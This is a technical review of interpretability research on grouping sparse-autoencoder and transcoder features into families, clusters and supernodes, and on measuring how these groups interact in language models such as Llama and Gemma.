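Sparse autoencoders often learn a general feature alongside several specific ones, such as a feature for sport and others for tennis and football. A *feature family* is a group of these features within one autoencoder, with the general feature called the parent and the specific ones its children. Researchers find families by looking at which features fire on the same inputs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced these families and a method for finding them. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses "family" differently, for image features that are rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

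### Feature splitting

A family is a group of features within one autoencoder's dictionary. Families are easy to confuse with feature splitting, which is a relationship between two dictionaries. Splitting happens when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same data and several narrow features replace one broad feature.

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, then matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the feature in a smaller one with the most similar decoder vector. All three astronomy dictionaries had a feature for periodicity, and the largest added narrower ones, such as quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of very bright galaxy). Some matches were meaningless. Features for Lyman break galaxies and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models in a larger dictionary matched one for luminous blue variables in a smaller dictionary, possibly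 because the acronyms LBG, LTB and LBV look alike. Features also did not split into a clean tree. Tracing a feature from the smallest dictionary directly to the largest usually gave a different set of descendants than tracing it through the middle one. The two sets usually overlapped by 0.6 or less, except for features that had hardly changed.

Features produced by splitting do not always form a family. If a larger dictionary has features for tennis and football but none for sport, the two rarely fire together and no parent feature links them. Even if a sport feature remains, the autoencoder can use one fewer active unit by keeping the sport feature off whenever the tennis feature fires and adding the sport direction to the tennis feature's output. Researchers call this absorption, and it removes the co-activation that would reveal the family.

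Some splitting may come from how researchers train autoencoders. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that standard training treats neighboring patches of an image as independent, which makes it easier for one object to be split across several features. Adding a term that links neighboring patches improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Preventing some of this splitting during training may therefore be better than clustering the fragments afterward.

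### From co-activation counts to families

O'Neill and colleagues used autoencoders to decompose text embeddings rather than activations from inside a language model. A text embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole text. An OpenAI model produced one embedding for each of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, and each field had its own autoencoders. Two features are co-active here if both fire on the same abstract.

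They also selected the features in advance. GPT-4o wrote a short label for each feature after seeing the five abstracts that activated it most and some that did not activate it. A smaller model then used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on six abstracts. A feature could join a family only if these predictions had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the truth and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.8. The method then has eight steps:

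1. For each pair of features i and j, count the abstracts on which both fire, n(ij).
2. Divide this count by n(i), the number of abstracts on which i fires.
3. Discard links below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that can connect the features without forming a loop.
5. Point each remaining link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
6. Start at each feature that has no incoming link and collect everything reachable from it. This is a family.
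7. Remove the parents, rebuild the tree and collect families again, for three rounds in total.
8. Treat two families as duplicates if the features they share make up more than 0.6 of all the features in either.

To extend the sport and tennis example, suppose that out of 10,000 texts, the sport feature fires on 1,000, the football feature on 300, the tennis feature on 100 and the Wimbledon feature on 20.

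| Pair | Texts with both | Divided by the rarer feature's count |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, tennis | 95 | 0.95 |
| Tennis, Wimbledon | 19 | 0.95 |
| Sport, football | 280 | 0.93 |
| Sport, Wimbledon | 18 | 0.90 |
| Football, Wimbledon | 1 | 0.05 |
| Tennis, football | 4 | 0.04 |

The threshold removes the last two links. Sport, tennis and Wimbledon still form a loop, so the spanning tree drops its weakest link, between sport and Wimbledon. The result is a family with sport at the top, football and tennis below it, and Wimbledon below tennis. Removing sport leaves tennis and Wimbledon as a family in the second round. The two families share two of four features, an overlap of 0.5, so the method keeps both.

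Step 2 gives two values for every pair, because the divisor can be either feature's count. Dividing by the count for sport instead of tennis would give the pair a score of 0.095. A spanning tree needs a single value, and the paper does not specify how to combine the two. The table uses the larger value, which is the overlap score from the previous section. With the smaller value, the link between sport and tennis would fall just below the threshold, and the method would tend to miss the rare child features it is meant to find.

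The larger value is high for any pair that includes a very frequent feature, which is a common weakness of overlap measures. A feature that fires on more than 10% of abstracts would pass the 0.1 threshold with almost every other feature. Typical pairs are less affected, because the average feature in these dictionaries fires on only 0.5% to 0.7% of abstracts, so a link of 0.1 is at least 14 times what chance would give.

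Families can share members, as in the example, and many features belong to no family, so the families do not form a partition. Using them in a quotient game requires assigning each shared feature to one family and treating each feature without a family as a group of one.

### How good are the families?

A typical family in the astronomy dictionary covers machine learning, with features for transformers, Gaussian processes, regression and other methods. To test the families, GPT-4o wrote a description of each one and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. A family counts as clean if its description reached 0.8 on both the F1 score and the correlation.

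The table gives O'Neill and colleagues' results for six autoencoders. The parent ratio compares how often child features fire with their parent and how often they fire with each other. The co-activation ratio compares how often pairs of features fire together when they are in the same family and when they are in different families. The weighted ratio also accounts for how strongly the features fire.

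| Abstracts | Features | Median family size | Parent ratio | Co-activation ratio | Weighted ratio | Features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 5 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 30% |
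| Machine learning | 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 41% |

Even with the advance selection, most features are not in a clean family, and O'Neill and colleagues describe the low-quality families as mostly spurious. Grouping features into families also leaves far too many pairs to test. If 41% of 9,216 features fell into separate families of seven and the rest stayed single, the number of pairs would fall only from 42.5 million to 17.9 million.

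The high ratios are partly built into the method, which chooses families for their high co-activation, so co-activation within families is bound to be higher than between them. The method also makes the more frequent feature the parent, and a frequent feature fires more often with everything. In the example, if all the features were independent, tennis would fire with sport on 10 texts and with football on 3, a ratio of 3.3 without any hierarchy. The parent ratios for machine learning are therefore poor evidence of a hierarchy, while those for astronomy are more convincing. A null model would help, such as one that shuffles each feature's firings across abstracts and reruns all eight steps, but neither ratio is compared with one.

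The smallest machine-learning dictionary has both the highest co-activation ratio, 8.35, and the lowest weighted ratio, 0.89. By the second measure, its features are slightly less similar within families than between them. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the researchers adjusted the co-activation counts for how often each feature fires but did not adjust the weighted version, so a few frequent features can dominate it. Even so, the grouping needs a further test before anyone relies on it, because two closely related measures give opposite results.

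The co-activation ratio is lowest in the largest dictionaries, where grouping would be most useful. The cause is unclear because the larger autoencoders also had more features active on each abstract (64 rather than 16), which raises co-activation between unrelated features.

O'Neill and colleagues tested an intervention on families by editing the embeddings of real search queries, turning all of a family's features up or down. A language model then judged from the search results which topic had changed. Editing a family worked better than rewriting the query in words only when they turned the family down. They suggest that removing a topic requires removing all of its features, while adding one doesn't require activating every child feature. This is encouraging for ablation, which also turns features off. However, an embedding is the model's final output, so no later layers respond to the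 edit, and turning off two families just subtracts two sets of vectors. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how families interact inside a network.

### Do related features point in the same direction?

If families were visible in the decoder vectors, they could be found without running the model. Studies seem at first to disagree on whether they are. The co-activation groups that Li and colleagues found match decoder geometry far better than chance, but O'Neill and colleagues looked for clusters in their decoder weights and found none. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, likewise found clusters of features in the activations of a chess program but not in the feature vectors.

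The disagreement probably comes from the size of the groups. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and showed results for only two or three groups. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They found the code and mathematics group with all five of their co-activation scores. Decoder directions thus seem to carry information about broad subject matter, but they could still be a poor guide to whether two features belong to the same family of six. Differences in models and data could also explain part of the disagreement.

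Groups this broad are of little use for measuring interactions, because nearly all the interactions would occur within them. Li and colleagues ask whether single features, groups or groups of groups are the right scale for studying a network, but leave the question open.

### Mutual information and token graphs

More recent work uses groups of intermediate size. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. They grouped about 65,000 features from a version of Llama-3.1-8B because a single behavior was often split over several narrow features. Treating each feature as on or off, they computed the mutual information between every pair and divided it by the square root of the product of the two features' entropies. For sport and tennis, this gives 0.15. They kept the top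 1% of pairs, ran the Leiden algorithm on the network these pairs formed, and discarded groups with fewer than four features, which left 814 groups.

The 814 groups form 330,891 pairs. At one second per ablation, testing them all would take about four days, compared with nearly 70 years for every pair of the original features. This grouping is therefore far more practical than the small families. However, the analysis ignored a catch-all group containing the remaining features, so it would miss any interactions involving them.

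The researchers used the groups to predict how training on the preference data would change the model's responses. The predictions matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9. This is evidence that the groups are a useful summary of behavior, but random groups of the same sizes might also average out noise, so it is unclear how much the choice of groups contributed. For a second analysis, the researchers regrouped the features by how their activity differed between preferred and rejected responses. The right way to group a dictionary's features can therefore depend on the question being studied.

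Leiden can also find groups that cross layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* describes one such group. An early feature fires on the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a feature two layers later fires on the word only when it refers to evidence in court.

For each of 2,048 features in GPT-2 small, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*) built a network of the 30 tokens that appear most often near strong activations, linking tokens that appear near each other. They then grouped features whose networks have a similar shape, even if the tokens differ. Nine of the ten groups consisted mostly of features for punctuation and other symbols.

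Purity is the share of features that match the most common type of token in their group. The token networks scored 0.760, decoder cosine 0.754 and a simple comparison of token counts 0.854. No decoder group had mostly alphabetic features, and the decoder grouping's overall purity was the same as its purity for symbols, so 0.754 is probably just the share of symbol features in the sample. If so, putting all 2,048 features into one group would score the same, and the token networks scored only slightly higher. Comparing the token-network groups with the decoder groups is more informative. They agreed no more than chance, scoring 0.002 on the adjusted Rand index, which has the same scale as adjusted mutual information. The probe text was synthetic and only about 79,000 tokens long, so these groups may not carry over to ordinary text.

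### Features that cover one continuous object

Some features belong together because they divide up a single continuous concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts such as years, colors, temperatures and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for each concept lie on a curve or surface, which the paper calls a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving the activations from the average for Wednesday toward the average for Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use this shape.

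An autoencoder can represent such an object in three ways:

- In capture, a small fixed set of features fires on every point of the object, and their strengths together give the position.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, like a tile, and features for different stretches rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many features overlap, with more of them than the object needs.

The autoencoders trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. Among the features for calendar years, many responded to the final digit, each firing on one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

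Tiles differ from the families described above because they don't need a parent. O'Neill and colleagues checked whether their families were manifolds of this kind and concluded that they were not. Tiles are also hard to find through co-activation, because features that divide up a concept tend to avoid one another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, in which sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it does not:

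p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to fire together or separately once the model has accounted for all the other features. Features with strong couplings of either sign go into the same group. These couplings describe when features fire, not how they affect the output, so they cannot replace measured interactions.

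Mutual information can also, in principle, detect when two features avoid firing together, but the effect on the score is tiny for rare features. Two features that each fire on 1% of texts and never together have a normalized mutual information of only 0.002. If they fired independently, they would fire together on one text in 10,000, so any method needs a lot of data to distinguish avoidance from coincidence.

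Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on the top three features for each of three concepts: colors, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly. Conditional co-activation is the same kind of score as O'Neill and colleagues' normalized count. Decoder cosine and ordinary correlation did not recover the groups. This test was very small, using only nine features chosen with labeled data, but the full method also found groups for temperature, colors and political bias without labels, and an unexpected group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because a feature that responds to several concepts blurs the result. Co-activation also cannot distinguish features that describe one object from features for separate things that often appear together, such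 as doctors and hospitals.

When several features tile a concept, it is better to ablate them as a group than one at a time. Removing one feature affects only one stretch of the concept, and amplifying one can push the activations off the curve into a state the model does not normally reach.

### What families mean for measuring interactions

Families make some joint effects hard to observe. In the running example, sport and tennis fire together on 95 texts, sport fires without tennis on 905, tennis fires without sport on 5, and neither fires on 8,995. An estimate of their interaction based only on the model's average output in these four situations would depend heavily on the five texts with tennis alone. If the output varies equally in all four situations, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.46 times the standard deviation of the output. With 2,500 texts in each situation, it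 would be 0.04 times the standard deviation, and reaching that precision with the natural proportions would take about 130 times as many texts. The five texts may also be unusual, since the tennis feature may have misfired on them.

Ablation avoids this problem for a parent and child because every measurement can use the same texts. A researcher can take the 95 texts on which both features fire and measure the output with both intact, with each ablated alone, and with both ablated. But the later layers rarely receive tennis without sport, so the result might partly reflect how the network handles an unfamiliar input.

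Interactions between siblings are harder to measure, because ablating a feature has an effect only when the feature is active. On a text about football, the tennis feature is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. If a is the football feature and b is the tennis feature, then v(ab) equals v(a) and v(b) equals v(∅), so the measured interaction is exactly zero. It can be nonzero only on the 4 texts where both features are active. Averaging over all 10,000 texts would divide the average interaction on those 4 texts by 2,500, and a researcher could easily conclude that the two features don't interact.

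To measure what the two features would do together, the researcher has to activate them together artificially, for instance by setting the tennis feature to a typical active value on texts about football. This measures how the network would respond to a rare combination, whereas the 4 texts on which both features are naturally active show how much the interaction matters in practice. Researchers should report the two results separately, along with the number of natural texts.

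The same issue affects interactions between whole families. Ablating the sport family on a given text usually removes the parent and one child, because the other children are already off. The family is a convenient unit because ablating it removes the topic whichever child is active. But the interaction between a sport family and a country family would then be an average over many pairs of children. If most of the texts are about football and Brazil, that average could hide a strong interaction between cricket and India. It is therefore worth checking how much the interaction varies from text to text before treating a weak average as evidence that two families are independent.

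## How are the features of one circuit grouped by what they do?

Feature families summarize a whole dictionary over thousands of texts. A researcher explaining how a model answered one question needs only the circuit, which is the set of components that produced that answer. Several methods now group these components by the part they play in the answer.

### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph is a map of the circuit for one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the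 most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts.

To explain a particular answer, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The adjusted model reproduces the original output exactly, and each feature's input becomes a weighted sum of what earlier nodes send it. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from node s to node t is

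A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" lead to features for writing D in the right position, which lead to a feature for writing "DAG".

An edge is not an interaction, but the graph does predict interactions. Suppose that no feature crosses its firing threshold when others are ablated. The score for an output token is then a sum over all paths through the graph, and ablating a feature removes the paths that pass through it. Let T be the total, P(a) and P(b) the contributions of the paths through a and through b, and P(a, b) the contribution of the paths through both. Then

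v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) = T − (T − P(b)) − (T − P(a)) + (T − P(a) − P(b) + P(a, b)) = P(a, b).

The same formula holds for two groups. It predicts zero interaction between components on separate paths, so the graph cannot show that one would take over if the other failed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. The graph also leaves out any effect a component has by changing where the model attends. An attribution graph is useful for choosing which pairs to test, but their interactions still need to be measured.

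These graphs are also very large. About a hundred features are active on each token, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still remain.

Researchers made the graphs readable by merging nodes into supernodes by hand. For a question about Dallas, for instance, they might merge all the features that respond to Texas and its cities. They judged each feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. This takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). In the 15 hand-annotated graphs used for comparison in the paper, annotators had sorted an average of 34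 features per graph into about seven supernodes.

### ADAG: grouping by inputs and outputs

Arora and colleagues published ADAG in April 2026 to automate this work. They applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though it also works with transcoder features. For each prompt, they keep the neurons whose activation times gradient exceeds 0.5% of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens.

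They argue that the evidence used in manual grouping is too local. In a random sample of neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. Effects can be distant too. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position. ADAG therefore traces each neuron back to the whole prompt and forward to the output:

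1. Compute the neuron's *input attribution*, a list with the entry xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ for each input token i, where m is the neuron's activation and xᵢ is the token's embedding.
2. Compute its *output contribution*, a list with the entry m · ∂yⱼ/∂m for each candidate output token j, where yⱼ is the token's score. The two lists together are the neuron's *attribution profile*.
3. For each pair of neurons in the same prompt, compute the cosine similarity a of their input lists and c of their output lists.
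4. Set negative values of a and c to zero and take their harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c).
5. Average the result over the prompts in which both neurons survived pruning. If there are none, the score is zero.
6. Run spectral clustering on the scores, with a number of groups chosen by hand.

The fourth step separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. The table compares this step with a plain average for three pairs of neurons with nearly the same inputs.

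| Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain average | ADAG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |

ADAG's score is low whenever either the input similarity or the output similarity is low, because it uses their harmonic mean. It also clamps negative values to zero, so a pair of features with opposite effects scores zero. In a plain average, a strong match on inputs could offset a conflict in outputs.

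But this protection applies only within a prompt, and the fifth step weakens it by averaging scores across prompts. Two neurons that score 0.8 in nine prompts and have opposite effects in a tenth still average 0.72. A pair that appears together in only one prompt is scored on that prompt alone, so a coincidence counts as much as a consistent pattern. Neurons that never appear together score zero, so the method cannot directly link a neuron that helps to name Texas with one that helps to name Ohio.

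The 64-group comparison described earlier used questions about state capitals. In that comparison, ADAG left 0.0% opposing pairs and k-means left 10.3%. The count of opposing pairs depends less on the method than the silhouette does, but it includes only pairs that disagree on every candidate output.

At this number of groups, the harmonic mean explains little of this improvement, and normalization mattered far more. With a plain average of the two similarities, clamped at zero, the same normalized spectral clustering left only 0.5% opposing pairs. With the harmonic mean but no normalization, 11.7% of pairs were opposing, which is worse than k-means. The uneven group sizes are a likely reason, since a huge group will contain opposing neurons under almost any similarity measure.

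### Three other ways to compare features

ADAG measures what each component does to the output. Three other methods rely mainly on when a feature is active or on a written description of it.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, groups transcoder features by how they respond to specially written prompts. For a question about the capital of the state containing Wilmington, a language model wrote probes such as "A state in the United States is Delaware". The method uses four or five probes per question and records where each feature fires on them. Fixed rules then give the feature a role:

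- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
- A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on words like "is" and "the" is a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word.
- A feature whose activity spreads across the sentence represents a relationship.
- Most other features represent a concept.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. The rules make it easy to see why a feature is in a group, but Birardi set the thresholds by hand. Changing any of the main thresholds by 10% altered the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the roles depend little on the exact values. The number of roles is less certain, since three standard clustering methods selected between 8 and 13 clusters rather than four. The rules also depend on a list of English function words, and the method failed on a French prompt. Its biggest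 weakness for measuring interactions is that it infers a "say X" role from where a feature fires, without measuring whether the feature makes the model output X.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the contexts in which features fire. They take the tokens that activate a feature most, weight each by its share of the total activation, and represent each token by the model's hidden states at every layer. A feature is then a distribution of weight over points in one large space, and features from different layers can be compared because they share that space. The distance between features i and j is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other:

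D(i, j) = min Σ π(p, q) · c(p, q)

Here c(p, q) is the distance between contexts p and q, and π(p, q) is the weight moved from p to q. The plan π must move all of i's weight and produce exactly j's.

Suppose contexts lie on a line. One feature has half its weight at 0 and half at 4, and another has all its weight at 2. Both have an average position of 2, so comparing averages would not distinguish them. The transport distance between them is 2, because every unit of weight has to move two steps. Two features can be close by this measure without ever firing on the same token, if they fire in similar contexts. This helps group features that each cover part of a concept, such as one day of the week, whose relationship co-activation often misses.

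Cao and colleagues prove that a feature joins the same group as it would with unlimited data if the error in its estimated distribution is less than half its margin. The margin is how much closer the feature is to its own group's center than to the next closest center. This protects against sampling error, but it doesn't guarantee that each group corresponds to a function. The hidden states reflect everything the model is computing at a token, not what the feature contributes, so two features with opposite effects could still have similar distributions.

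Patel and colleagues use the simplest design. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each transcoder feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. The language model isn't given the attribution edges or each feature's layer and token position, so it groups features by what they usually mean rather than by how they are connected in this circuit.

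### Are the groups coherent?

Patel and colleagues tested their groups by describing each supernode to a language model and asking which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. The other nine came from features left ungrouped in the same graph. The model answered correctly 93.4% of the time for the automatic groups, 66.6% for the human ones and 22.1% for random groups.

The automatic groups may not be that much better than the human ones. People had grouped only a few dozen features, so the wrong answers probably still included many features that would have fitted a supernode. The automatic method had already sorted the whole graph, which made the wrong answers easier to rule out. When it sorted only the 50 most influential features and produced groups closer in size to the human ones, it scored 80.8%. In a second quiz, which used texts instead of feature descriptions, the automatic groups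 from the whole graph scored 83.2% and the human groups 81.8%.

Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 circuits. A language model captioned half of a supernode's members and then tried to pick out the other half from a mixed set. The table shows its accuracy.

| How features are compared | Gemma-2-2B, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma-2-2B, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
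| Optimal transport | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Decoder distance | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.58 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Effect of one feature on another | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Optimal transport scores best or ties for best in every column, but it never leads the closest alternative by more than 0.02. The comparison doesn't include a random grouping, so it is hard to tell how good a score of 0.64 is. The last row also shows that the test rewards groups whose features share a meaning. It would penalize a group of features that affect one another strongly but don't share a meaning, even though they may belong to the same mechanism.

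Birardi compared probe prompting with clustering by cosine similarity. Features in the probe prompting groups peaked on the same token more consistently (0.425 against 0.183) and had more similar activation patterns (0.762 against 0.130). This is weak evidence for his method, because it uses peak tokens and activation patterns to form the groups.

Even a high coherence score is weak evidence of what a group of features does. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one that gets the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the answer. Of the 1,885 supernodes the method produced, only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a digit or a symbol in the prompt. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the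 feature quiz. A researcher measuring interactions between these supernodes would be studying how digit detectors combine, and could miss the two routes.

Tests between groups also miss any component that belongs to no group. On questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues' method grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons. Transcoder features may well be easier to describe, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the neuron graphs were larger (about 148 nodes each, compared with about 45) and probably included more nodes of little importance. The number of grouped components per graph was similar, at 32 neurons and 27 features. In Birardi's first five graphs, grouped features carried on average 54% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 70% for all features. For both methods, it would be sensible to ablate the ungrouped components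 together, as one extra group, and measure how much the output changes.

### Do supernodes affect the answer?

The question about Dallas has become a standard test because its circuit is well understood. The model first recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons from their whole set of capital questions into 64 clusters and switched off one cluster at a time. With everything intact, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Most clusters made little difference, but these three did:

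| Cluster switched off | Probability of "Austin" | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | below 0.2% | "Texas" rises to 93.4% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas" falls slightly |

These effects fit the two-step account. Without the first cluster, the model identifies the state with less confidence, and without the second it stops at the state. The third cluster normally works against the right answer, so ADAG's similarity measure should keep groups like it separate.

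The result for the middle step is less clear on other questions. When the answer was Sacramento, switching off the "Los Angeles California" cluster left the answer's probability at 89.1%, compared with about 93% after removing clusters for unrelated states. Other components probably carry the same information, either alongside the cluster or instead of it. The effect of switching off "capital city first token" did carry over to this question, raising the probability of "California" to 87.1%. A cluster can therefore be labeled accurately but matter much more on some questions than on others.

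In a separate experiment on harmful medical advice, scaling single clusters up or down greatly changed how often the model gave such advice.

Patel and colleagues checked the middle step on 100 questions, half about US states and half about countries. Their method found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but ungrouped, and in the third, the graph contained none. The language model that did the grouping was given the question and surely had the information that Dallas is in Texas, so it may have been biased toward forming a Texas group. Steering the supernodes provides independent support for the grouping. Switching them off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, even on questions the model under study had initially got wrong.

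Birardi ran a more demanding test in a 2026 revision written with Gonçalo Paulo. They tried to make the model replace one answer with another. For instance, they suppressed the features for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota to see whether the model would name Saint Paul. They repeated the test with random features from outside the supernodes, matched for number and layer.

| Topic | Swaps that worked, supernodes | Swaps that worked, random | Original answer suppressed, supernodes | Original answer suppressed, random |
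|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 6.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

Supernodes were much better than random features at producing a specific new answer, but random features suppressed the old answer nearly as well on US states and better on the other three topics. Part of this suppression may come from multiplying the target features by 20. Even so, a drop in the right answer is poor evidence that a supernode has been identified correctly, unless matched random groups cause a clearly smaller drop. Arora and colleagues' test on capitals lacks this comparison, although their clusters' specific effects, such as "Texas" replacing "Austin", are harder to explain as general damage.

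When Birardi chose the best strength and combination of supernodes for each pair, the success rate on US states rose to 72.8%. Features with the same total influence, selected only for high influence, reached 4.2%. The supernodes had an advantage in this comparison because Birardi tested the high-influence features only as a single set. The test also doesn't compare probe prompting with any other way of grouping features.

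### Has anyone tested two supernodes together?

None of the experiments above includes all four measurements needed to calculate an interaction. Arora and colleagues and Patel and colleagues steered one supernode at a time, and Cao and colleagues judged theirs by captions. Birardi changed several supernodes at once, but swapped them instead of ablating them and did not calculate interactions.

The published figures give a lower limit on the interaction between the two most important clusters in the Dallas circuit, if the score is the probability of "Austin". That probability is 0.965 with both clusters on, 0.527 with only "Dallas Texas" off, and at most 0.002 with only "capital city first token" off. It cannot be less than zero with both off, so the interaction is at least 0.965 − 0.527 − 0.002 + 0 = 0.436.

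The positive interaction here doesn't establish that the two clusters form a chain, although we would expect one from a chain. Turning off the second cluster already lowers the probability of "Austin" to almost zero. Any other cluster whose removal noticeably lowers that probability would therefore also have a positive interaction with the second cluster, whether or not the two are connected. Using the token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability, would avoid this floor. The single ablations don't limit the logit in the same way, so measuring the interaction in logits requires a run with both clusters off.

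Arora and colleagues list 25 clusters for the Dallas prompt, which form 300 pairs. At one second per ablation, jointly ablating every pair would take five minutes. The results could then be compared with the interactions predicted from the paths in the attribution graph. A negative interaction between two clusters on separate paths would reveal a backup missing from the graph.

Birardi's swaps come closest to a joint test. Each question has a middle step, such as the state, and an answer, such as the capital. He swapped the supernodes for the middle step alone, the answer alone, and both together, using fixed strengths. The last column is the joint success rate minus the sum of the two separate rates. This approximates the interaction because the model should almost never give the target answer without a swap.

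| Topic | Middle step only | Answer only | Both | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | −0.3 |
| Books | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | −6.6 |
| Products | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | +8.3 |
| Paintings | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | −6.7 |

The effects of the two swaps look almost perfectly additive for US states, which have by far the most data. The differences for books and paintings are each six pairs out of 90, so they deserve little weight.

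A different score could change even the result for US states. Birardi also reports the target answer's best lead over the other answers, in logits. This lead averaged 2.38 with the state swapped, 0.63 with the capital swapped and 4.00 with both. The interaction is 4.00 − 2.38 − 0.63 = 0.99, plus the lead with no swap, which the results do not include. That lead is probably well below −0.99, because the unmodified model usually favors the original answer. If so, the interaction is negative, and the effects of the two swaps partly overlap. This doesn't show up in success rates, which measure only whether the target answer appeared.

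Swapping more supernodes sometimes lowered the success rate. Swapping the city supernodes as well lowered it from 43.6% to 31.5% on US states, and swapping the character supernodes as well lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6% on books. Birardi suggests that these extra features represent the model's input rather than the answer it should give. But some failures happened only because the amplification was too strong. Of 42 failed swaps to the target Tulsa, Oklahoma, 37 succeeded when he reduced the multiplier from 20 to 5. An apparent conflict between supernodes may therefore come from the size of the intervention, so it is worth repeating the measurement at several strengths.

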